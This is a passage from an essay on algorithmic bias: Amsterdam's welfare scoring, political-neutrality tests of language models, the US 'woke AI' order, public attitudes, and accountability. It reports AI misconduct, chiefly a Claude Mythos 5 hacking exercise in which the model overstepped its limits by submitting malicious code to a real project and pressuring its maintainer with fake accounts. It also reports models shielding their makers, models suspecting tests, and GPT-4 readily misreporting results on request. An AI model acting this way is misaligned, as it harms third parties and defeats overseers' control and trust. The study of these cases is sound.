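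Whatever the cause, a test on old cases had failed to predict how the program would treat new applicants. Hilde Weerts, who researches algorithmic fairness, told the university magazine Cursor in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, was last changed in September 2025. It marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists more equal treatment as one of the program's advantages.

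Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, though its own analysis had found that they, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, and the consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. One reason may be that the city had measured the program's bias just before it would have had to defend the program in public, while nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

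Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city, objected to the goal. He thought no adjustment could make it right to judge people by what others had done, and he asked why the city didn't build a program to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

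## Tests of neutrality in language models

To test a language model for neutrality, researchers first have to decide what a neutral answer would look like, and they have to rely on some of their own values to do so. They can't use later events to check whether a chatbot's answer about abortion was neutral, the way Amsterdam could compare its program's flags with what investigators later found.

### How values enter a language model

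A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and it picks up opinions and phrases that are common in that text. People or other programs then rate its answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that both the text and the ratings can be biased, often by accident but sometimes deliberately, to shape the output.

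Developers also write down principles and train models to follow them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some character traits the company rewards when it trains Claude. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is not to push people to challenge their own perspectives, a value many teachers would reject.

A company can change how a finished model behaves, without new training, by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by the head of engineering at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that somebody had changed the instructions for its model, Grok, to turn away queries that brought up sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

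In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that an AI system has no inherent values, only programmed ones, and that people should therefore ask whose interests it serves and what is given up to serve them. "Programmed" describes values set by a system prompt better than values learned from training text. Nobody decided what attitude to taxation a model would learn from millions of web pages, but a developer who tests for that attitude and leaves it unchanged has decided to keep it.

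### Why political neutrality may be impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no model can fully achieve it. Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which not every political view shares. The middle of the political spectrum isn't neutral either, because moderate views are also political positions. Staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that a model was neutral, since its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. A model also picks its words partly at random, so even if its answers were balanced on average, some would lean one way.

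These arguments are convincing against what Phillips-Brown calls global neutrality. They are weaker against local neutrality, since a model could still give supporters and opponents of a carbon tax equally good help. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways to approximate it:

- A single answer can refuse the question, avoid it by discussing something related, present every reasonable view, or take a side and say so.
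- Over many conversations, a model can treat all users alike or mirror each user's own views, or its developer can publish an account of its leanings.
- People can also have a choice of models that lean in different directions.

Methods for making a language model neutral have drawbacks. A model that is asked what share of the budget should go to schools might avoid the question by stating the current share, but a reader could take that figure as a recommendation. If a model is to present every reasonable view, somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Some methods also conflict, because a model that mirrors each user can't treat all users alike.

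Fisher and colleagues decided which of these methods suited each kind of question, then tested which ones several models used. They wanted several viewpoints on ordinary political opinions, but direct answers on rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, offered several viewpoints on 99.3% of the opinion questions, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side on about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints on 68.8% of the questions about universal rights, which the researchers counted as excessive caution. They therefore treated human rights as settled and most other political questions as open, which is reasonable, but someone who disputes one of those rights would not call it neutral.

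All of these models are now old, and the labels are rough. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and people who checked a small sample agreed with its labels 75% of the time.

### How two developers test for bias

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that pairs requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican ones. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

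The Claude models ran with a system prompt instructing them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic says such instructions can make a substantial difference, so their absence may explain part of GPT-5's lower score, though Gemini came first without them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. But two models may agree because they learned from similar text. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

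This test measures whether a model helps equally with opposing requests. It is based on the value of leaving people free to form their own judgements, and on the assumption that both sides are entitled to equally good assistance. It doesn't measure accuracy, which Anthropic lists as a separate aim, so a model could do well by giving both sides equally detailed falsehoods. Anthropic chose an intermediate level of strictness, noting that almost no model would pass if the test compared enough features of each pair of responses, and that comparing only length would miss slanted wording.

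OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that uses single questions instead of pairs. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing to answer without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

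Here neutrality means following OpenAI's own standard of objectivity, published in its Model Spec. Under this standard, an openly stated political opinion is a fault, although Fisher and colleagues count a clearly labelled opinion as one way of approximating neutrality. The standard also requires balance only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints", and somebody has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. Even the ideal answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate the standard did not score zero.

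The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that one in ten of those was biased. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how seldom people ask politically slanted questions.

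### Neutrality as equal approval from both sides

Both companies let a model decide whether an answer was fair. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead had people who disagreed with one another judge the answers. They chose 20 divisive American issues and took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. The 7,434 participants stated their position on an issue, read an answer without knowing which model had written it, and said how much they approved of it.

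A neutral answer, on this definition, has to meet two conditions. First, no other answer could please one side more without pleasing the other less. Economists call the set of answers that meet this condition the Pareto frontier. Second, of the answers on the frontier, it must have the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|, between the two sides' average approval scores, s₁ and s₂.

The table gives average approval over all 20 issues, on a scale from 0 (everyone strongly disapproved) to 1 (everyone strongly approved).

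| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

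Grok's default answers show why the definition needs both conditions. The two sides approved of them almost equally, but both preferred the two-paragraph answer. Grok's answers were on the frontier for only one of the 20 issues, while the two-paragraph answer was on it for 17 and was the most neutral of the eight answers for 12.

The other four models' default answers pleased liberals more. Conservatives approved of the two-paragraph answer nearly as much as liberals did, which a general distrust of AI wouldn't explain. The lean also varied by issue. On school vouchers, most of the default answers were more popular with conservatives. Some disputes, such as those over labour unions and the death penalty, barely followed the liberal–conservative division, so a test that compares only left and right could miss a bias on them.

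On average, approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced two-paragraph answer than for an answer that argued the participant's own side. On abortion, though, conservative approval fell by 26%. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". Someone who thinks a policy is wrong has no reason to see giving its supporters equal space as neutral.

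Stray and colleagues acknowledge the values in their definition. They think it is better for opponents to share a source of information they all trust than for each side to have its own, and they draw on John Stuart Mill's argument that people should hear opposing views in their most persuasive form. The definition also gives the two sides equal weight regardless of size, though the researchers note that others could weight them by size.

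An answer could also be rated neutral despite containing a falsehood, if both sides approved of it. The researchers limited the study to disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They suspect that hostile readers would catch false claims, but they didn't test this.

### Whether models protect their makers

A model could treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still favour the company that built it. Finke and Casper tested for this by asking 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 news stories that made one of those companies look bad. They used 25 kinds of request, such as asking whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the chief executive. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was. The researchers had registered their method in advance, which prevented them from choosing the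 analysis after seeing the results.

A test of whether language models favour their makers can't just compare each model's treatment of its maker with its treatment of other companies, because some companies' scandals are worse. Suppose Company A's models score 0.50 for favourability on stories about A and 0.45 on stories about its rivals. The difference of 0.05 might only mean that A's scandals are milder. But if the rivals' models score 0.40 on the stories about A and 0.45 on the others, a difference of −0.05, this suggests that A's scandals are slightly worse. The partiality of A's models is the first difference minus the second, or 0.10.

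By a more elaborate version of this calculation, partiality was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic, 0.036 for OpenAI, and close to zero for Alibaba, Meta and Google. On the judges' five-point scale, xAI's figure is about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's is less than 0.15. Nobody would notice an effect as small as OpenAI's in a single conversation, but these companies' models answer questions from a great many people.

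This is a test of local neutrality, since it excludes only the maker's interests. It assumes that a product shouldn't serve its manufacturer at the user's expense. The test doesn't establish which account of a scandal is accurate, because it uses rivals' models as the standard of comparison, and they could be too harsh where the company's own models are fair.

It also does not establish the cause. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have wanted this behaviour or produced it by accident, for example by training on its employees' writing, or that the model might have come to protect its maker's reputation without anyone training it to. As possible evidence of intention, they cite a passage in Anthropic's published principles where the company tells Claude to be careful about harming its reputation. But the passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, so it is weak evidence that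 Anthropic wanted Claude to play down bad news.

For all four companies with a clear effect, the newest model was the least partial. Developers may be making their models less partial, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, Claude models raised the possibility that the researchers were testing them, for instance to see whether they would treat invented documents that made Anthropic look bad as real.

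### When a model's answers and actions differ

All these tests grade what a model writes, which can be a poor guide to what it does when it can act. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with the safeguards that normally restrict hacking switched off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though no harm resulted.

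The Institute then replayed the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They add that it frequently gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated, and that other companies' models behaved similarly. The exercise was not about politics, but it is a reason not to infer a model's actions from its stated judgements.

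### The American government's demand for neutral models

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It allows exceptions for national security systems (ETO AGORA, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, 2025). The order applies only to government purchases, but it has probably influenced other customers' models too, since Stray and colleagues report that companies responded by tuning their models against various neutrality tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Anthropic published its own test while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

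In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, explained how to apply the order. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires new contracts for language models to include terms on both principles. Sellers must provide an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) wrote in a letter that agencies must enforce the two principles. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

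There is a good case for some rule of this kind. Public officials serve people of every political persuasion, and a model that slants a benefits letter or a policy summary does so in the government's name. Fisher and colleagues mention government among the institutions where neutrality is useful, and argue that neutrality respects people's freedom to make up their own minds. The memo is also fairly mild. It relies mainly on disclosure and tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring companies to hand over sensitive technical data.

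The main objection to the order is that it takes a side in defining bias. The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases and social agendas it is meant to keep out, according to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) observes that the order's definition of political bias leans towards the government's own position on such issues. A company that wanted to keep its federal contracts could reasonably conclude that slanting a model towards diversity programmes was riskier than slanting it against them.

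Under the neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An unintended slant that a model picked up from its training text may therefore not break the rule, and a developer could arguably keep a deliberate slant by disclosing it. The two principles can also conflict. If one side of a dispute relies more on false claims, a model that prioritizes accuracy will contradict that side more often, and that side's supporters may call the model biased.

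OMB doesn't set a passing score or prescribe a test. An agency that wants more evidence can ask for the results of the seller's own bias evaluations, and the memo gives pairs of politically opposed prompts as an example. The seller can therefore choose the definition of neutrality that the agency uses to judge its model, which can affect the result. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's older models on OpenAI's test, but came fifth out of six on Anthropic's. Neither test was designed to detect a slant towards the government itself. Researchers could look for one by adapting Finke and Casper's method to compare the output of agencies' models with that of other customers' models on news that embarrasses the administration.

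## What people believe about algorithms, and how it changes their conduct

People deal with algorithms according to what they believe about them, whether or not the beliefs are true. A rejected applicant who thinks a score is impartial may see no reason to appeal, and a manager who thinks so may not check it. Pollsters have asked the public about these beliefs, and social scientists have studied the people who build the algorithms. But people don't always act on what they tell a pollster, so testing whether a belief changes conduct requires an experiment.

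### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018) found that 40% of Americans thought a computer program could make decisions free from human bias, while 58% thought programs would always reflect their designers' biases. Half of adults under 30 thought an unbiased program was possible, compared with 34% of those aged 50 and over. The poll covered 4,594 adults and had a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public attitudes toward algorithms shaped by privacy concerns, desire for ‘human element’*.

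The question was about what is possible, so some of the 40% may have thought no existing program was free of bias. The 58% did not necessarily prefer human decisions either. One man who approved of scoring prisoners for parole admitted such a program would have flaws but thought letting people decide was "far more flawed".

Pew also described four programs and asked people about them. One gave consumers a financial score based on much more than their finances, one scored prisoners' risk for parole hearings, one analysed videos of job interviews, and one screened CVs. Majorities called all four unacceptable, including 68% for the financial score and 56% for the parole score. Some respondents distinguished between whether a score works and whether it is fair, since 54% thought the financial score would be good at finding suitable customers but only 32% thought it would be fair to consumers.

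Among people who found the parole score unacceptable, 26% said that every person or case is different, and about as many said that the score left no room for people to change or might use poor information. Only 9% mentioned bias or profiling. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to call the parole score unfair (61% to 49%), but also more likely to call the financial score fair (45% to 25%).

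Popular Science's *Algorithms aren’t all created equal* criticises the poll for not separating algorithms that people write from "black-box" ones. Respondents may therefore have had different programs in mind when they answered the question about bias.

More recent polls cover AI in general. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but that they are much less comfortable with AI making decisions about them. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, almost back to its 2023 level. Only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

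Young adults are now especially negative about AI. Nearly half of those under 30 expect it to do more harm than good, although in 2018 their age group was the most likely to believe that a program could be unbiased. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has changed their mind, because most of the people who were under 30 in 2018 are now 30 or older, and someone can think an unbiased program is possible and still expect AI to do harm.

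### What machine-learning papers praise

Research papers offer some evidence of what the developers of these methods value, because authors tend to praise what they expect their colleagues to admire. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers, including Ravit Dotan, read the main non-technical parts sentence by sentence and recorded a value whenever a sentence presented a property of the research as desirable.

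Performance came up in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Only 15% explained how the project would meet a social need, another 17% named a need without explaining the connection, and 68% named none. Two papers mentioned that the work might do harm, and only one of them discussed it.

The exact shares depend on how the researchers sorted the sentences. Pairs of researchers agreed 87% of the time, but a stricter measure of agreement on the values in each paper was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) quotes an earlier figure of 87% for performance. But these differences are far too small to explain the gap between performance and social need.

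The silence about harm is harder to interpret. A paper on a faster way to fit a formula may say little about justice even if its author thinks that programs are full of values. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers because these reflect and shape what the field rewards, so the results don't describe the average paper. They also argue that researchers define values such as performance in ways that help people who are already powerful. They note as background that the share of papers with authors from companies rose from 24% to 55% in ten years, but this doesn't show whether the companies changed what counts as good performance.

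*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. The researchers detected ten values using word lists that they had checked against sentences labelled by hand. Papers on computer vision stressed performance, generalisation and novelty, while those on operating systems stressed efficiency and performance. Papers in fields that combine computing with another subject, such as computational biology, were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention novelty. These differences suggest that a field's priorities depend partly on its customs and purposes. However, Birhane and colleagues had warned that automatic methods miss subtly expressed values, and Jiang and colleagues found that authors usually express values indirectly.

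A field's tests can also favour some values over others. Suppose one method recognises 80% of pictures after training on 1,000 examples and 85% after training on a million, while another improves from 60% to 95%. A clinic with 1,000 scans should use the first method, but the second would win a contest that supplies a million pictures.

Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that something like this happened with deep learning, which uses networks of many layers and usually needs a lot of data. After a deep-learning program won the ImageNet picture-recognition contest in 2012, researchers increasingly tested methods with large amounts of data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best. The computing power used for the most important results had doubled about every two years before 2012, but afterwards it doubled every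 3.4 months. Dotan and Milli think that such tests favour organisations that can afford the computers, and do some harm to privacy and the environment.

ImageNet's organisers started the contest in 2010, before deep learning won it, so they presumably didn't design it to make deep learning look good. Progress since then suggests that the field chose a productive method. Dotan and Milli could accept both points, because their complaint is partly about drawbacks that an accuracy contest doesn't measure. But they support it with an argument and the history of one case, and don't measure how much the tests changed anyone's choice of method.

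### How practitioners regard neutrality

Data scientists disagree about whether values belong in their work. In *Atomist or Holist?*, Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2023) trace the arguments over ethics at AI conferences to a conflict between two outlooks. Many of these conferences now ask authors to write about the social effects of their research.

Atomists want to keep facts and values apart. They see themselves as solving technical puzzles and think policymakers should decide what to do with the solutions. They also fear that scientists who put values into their work will end up with dogma, as happened in the Soviet Union. Holists think facts and values are inseparable. They believe data scientists have a duty to protect the public from the technology's harms because they understand it better than the public does. Holists also fear a society run by experts who answer to no one.

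Greene and colleagues place themselves at different points between the two outlooks. They describe types, so they don't estimate how many data scientists hold either view. An atomist needn't believe that a lender's program is neutral. He can agree that its threshold reflects the lender's interests but say that choosing it isn't his job.

Practitioners may call a goal subjective and still present the results as objective. *The Objective Function* (Moss, 2021), an anthropology dissertation, describes nearly two years of fieldwork at places that included a machine-learning lab in New York and two data-science training courses. At a meeting in 2018, the lab's staff were looking for a product that would show off a new technique. Markus, a senior researcher, told them that "your objective function is subjective", and that the more fully they described their objective, the easier it would be to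 automate everything else. He was serious, and he meant that they could choose whatever goal they liked, not that the method was flawed.

Moss argues that people like Markus use the objective function both to set the computer's goal and to claim that they pursue that goal objectively. On this account, much of a program's authority comes from the institutions that use it. A program may take decisions away from a judge or a loan officer, but the court or the bank keeps its power. Moss also found that practitioners tend to respond to criticism by doing more technical work of their own, for instance on fairness measures, while still resisting outside control. Fieldwork of this kind can't show how common Markus's attitude is, but it suggests that the public may come to regard a program as objective even if its builders know they chose its goal.

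### Less outrage at a program than at a person

People tend to be less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies using invented hiring cases, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*.

In the first study, 230 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the screener of its applications gave women lower ratings. Some participants read that the screener was a personnel specialist, and the rest read that it was an algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the algorithm's objectivity at 51 and the specialist's at 25. They rated the algorithm's prejudice at 54 and the specialist's at 72. The two had treated women in the same way, so the difference came from the participants' ideas about algorithms and people. Because 51 is near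 the middle of the scale, participants seem to have considered the algorithm only moderately objective.

The second study measured outrage among 770 people. Outrage averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small to medium. Statistically, the difference in perceived prejudice accounted for the whole gap.

The size of this effect calls for some caution. The result was not statistically significant in the first 240 people, so Bigman and colleagues recruited more, and they did the same in a later study. Adding participants after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely, but they publicly registered the additions in advance and the findings passed a stricter statistical test. They also found the effect in five more of their own studies. In the largest, with about 1,500 people in Britain,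 it was 0.26 standard deviations.

Ignorance about computers doesn't seem to explain the effect. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, outrage averaged 6.16 out of 7 for an algorithm and 6.60 for a person. The gap was widest among those who said they knew the most about AI.

What people know about an algorithm's programmers also affects how much its discrimination outrages them. In another study, participants read that an algorithm had penalised women's applications, and some also read about the company that made it. If the company was known for treating women badly, outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7, almost the same as the 5.85 for a human culprit. If women ran the company and it paid both sexes equally, the same discrimination drew less outrage, averaging 4.96.

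If outrage is partly a response to ill will, it makes sense to feel less of it towards an algorithm, which has no will. But it would be a mistake to excuse the employer as well, since the employer chose the algorithm and the women still lost the jobs. Participants tended to make this mistake. They were less likely to find a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

Using an algorithm doesn't always protect a company from anger. In a study of 458 people, participants were angrier at a company that screened applications with an algorithm than at one that used a human screener, by 24 points to 11, even before they heard about any discrimination. After they heard about it, anger rose to 65 and 60 respectively, a difference that could easily be random. The discrimination added less anger when an algorithm was responsible, but the company ended up no better off. A company may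 also get less credit for good results. When the screening favoured women and the company did unusually well on gender equality, people rated it less positively if an algorithm was responsible.

Bigman and colleagues wrongly predicted that people would be more outraged by an algorithm if they read that it formed tastes and opinions like a human being. Among 737 people, this description raised the prejudice they saw in the algorithm from 46 to 60, but outrage stayed at 52. Something other than perceived prejudice must therefore also affect outrage.

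### Cheating by choosing a vague goal

Handing a task to a machine can also make people less honest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature), using a game that psychologists often use to study cheating. A participant watches ten rolls of a die, reports each result and earns one cent for every point reported. Because nobody else sees the rolls, a participant who rolls a 2 can report a 6 and earn four extra cents.

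In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were nearly the same.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
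| They chose example reports for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People who wrote a rule had to state the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a 6 for every 2. People who used the dial could ask for profit and leave the machine to work out how to get it. Köbis and colleagues think this made it easier for people to cheat without seeing themselves as dishonest. That is plausible, but participants' answers to questions about their moral feelings showed no clear pattern, and the researchers didn't test whether people who thought the machine was neutral cheated more.

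Setting the dial is like setting a goal for a company's scoring program, because the managers may never discuss the methods the program finds. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-hailing algorithm designed to maximise profit, which prompted drivers to move elsewhere so that a shortage would push up fares. In such a case, the managers can truthfully say they never told the program to create a shortage.

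The experiments don't establish that people ask machines to cheat more than they ask other people to. Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model, and found no clear difference in how much cheating the participants requested. In a similar tax game, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%, a real but small difference.

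GPT-4 obeyed instructions to cheat much more often than human assistants did. In the die game, people obeyed 42% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying, while GPT-4 obeyed 93%. In the tax game, people obeyed 26% and GPT-4 obeyed 61%. These figures come from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. A manager with a dishonest plan may therefore face less risk of refusal from software than from staff. The most effective way to stop the model from misreporting results was to forbid it explicitly at the end of the user's instructions. The models tested are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

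### When people refuse to rely on a score

People can be more averse to an accurate algorithm than to a less accurate human, according to evidence from 2015 cited by Vancompernolle Vromman et al. Their attitude also depends on the task. According to a review of earlier research in *Ruled by robots* (2024), people are willing to leave analysis to an algorithm but reluctant to give it social tasks, and they particularly dislike it making moral decisions. They may consider an algorithm less fair in such tasks because they think it lacks intuition.

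The experiments on outrage and cheating also showed signs of this reluctance. Bigman and colleagues' participants found it less acceptable for an algorithm to screen applications (57 points) than for a person to do it (73 points). In both the die game and the tax game, 74% of the people who had delegated the task to a human and to a machine said they would rather do it themselves in future, including even most of the cheaters.

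People may therefore call an algorithm more objective than a person and still not want it to decide. Professionals don't automatically follow scores either. The scores hardly affected the American admissions officers' choices, and most of the judges who overrode an algorithm would have done better to follow it.

Neither study varied what the officials believed about the score. An experimenter could do that by giving two groups of caseworkers the same fraud scores and telling only one group that the scores were neutral. If that group followed the scores more often, the belief would have changed its decisions. But caseworkers could react the same way to accurate scores and useless ones, so the experimenter would still have to investigate the claimants to find out whether the scores were accurate.

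## Who answers for decisions made with algorithms

Only a person or an organisation can answer for a scoring program's wrong decision, because the program can't apologise, justify itself or pay compensation. Véliz argues that this is why people wronged by an algorithm turn to those who designed and ran it. Even Semler, who thinks a machine could one day be a moral agent, doesn't claim that a loan score is one.

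Being accountable means having to explain and justify a decision, and to bear the consequences or make amends if it was wrong. People can be accountable without being to blame. For example, a bank may owe a customer an explanation and a refund for a mistake that none of its staff could have foreseen. But some philosophers think that machine-learning programs now cause harms for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

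### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A man who burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. This division works because the maker and the user both know what a candle normally does.

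Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory and could learn only by making some mistakes. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to take responsibility, and he calls this a responsibility gap. He expects the gap to widen because he doesn't think society can realistically give up such machines.

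Another of Matthias's examples seems to point the other way. A program looks for lung cancer in microscope images, in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and took much less care to prevent false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm, provided people knew the program's limits beforehand. But he also says the programmer correctly decided to shift the errors towards the less dangerous kind.

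Suppose an algorithm screens 10,000 people for cancer, and 100 of them have it. If it misses 1% of the cancers and raises a false alarm for 20% of the healthy people, it will miss one patient and tell 1,980 healthy people they may have cancer. No one can know in advance who these people will be, but whoever chose the algorithm's settings could have foreseen roughly how many there would be, and should be able to explain why that number was acceptable.

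Matthias anticipates this kind of answer and says that statistics about a machine's usual performance can't guarantee against a particular error, so they don't settle who is responsible for it. He may be right about blame for a single diagnosis, but someone can still answer for the policy that produced it. People often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car by the time it crashes but could have stopped drinking earlier.

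The gap is also narrower for programs that don't learn while in use. A bank that fits a credit model and doesn't update it can test the same formula it will apply to customers. Matthias would point out that the makers of a neural network can only test it, since they can't read what it has learned. But a maker who could have run a test and didn't bears some responsibility. His argument fits AI agents better, because they may act in ways nobody planned, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it submitted malicious code to a real software project. Even in that case, people had decided to give the model internet access and switch off its safeguards.

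### Why it is hard to find the person who should answer

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from answering for harm done with computers. She and three colleagues updated them for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022). Unlike Matthias, they think the barriers come mostly from how companies make and sell software, and that people could lower them.

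Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability "many hands". In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor follow-up of accident reports, and the researchers who studied the case found it hard to blame any one person. Machine learning involves even more people. One group defines the task, another trains the model and a third monitors its performance. Many companies also start from a model that another company trained for general use. If the company that trained it never said what it was suitable for, both companies may be partly at fault.

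Another barrier to accountability is the belief that bugs are inevitable. Programmers have long used this belief to excuse coding mistakes, and the excuse is more plausible for learning programs, which everybody expects to make some errors. People also use the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting.

Cooper and colleagues show how the two excuses can work together. Suppose engineers promise that a program for detecting tumours will be right 94% of the time. If it is wrong about six patients in every hundred, they can say it is performing as promised, and if it does worse, they can call the difference a bug. A patient with a missed tumour gets no explanation either way. Cooper and colleagues accuse Northpointe of a similar move, because it blamed COMPAS's unequal errors on the conflict between fairness measures. Chouldechova proved that the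 conflict is real, but somebody still chose which measure to satisfy.

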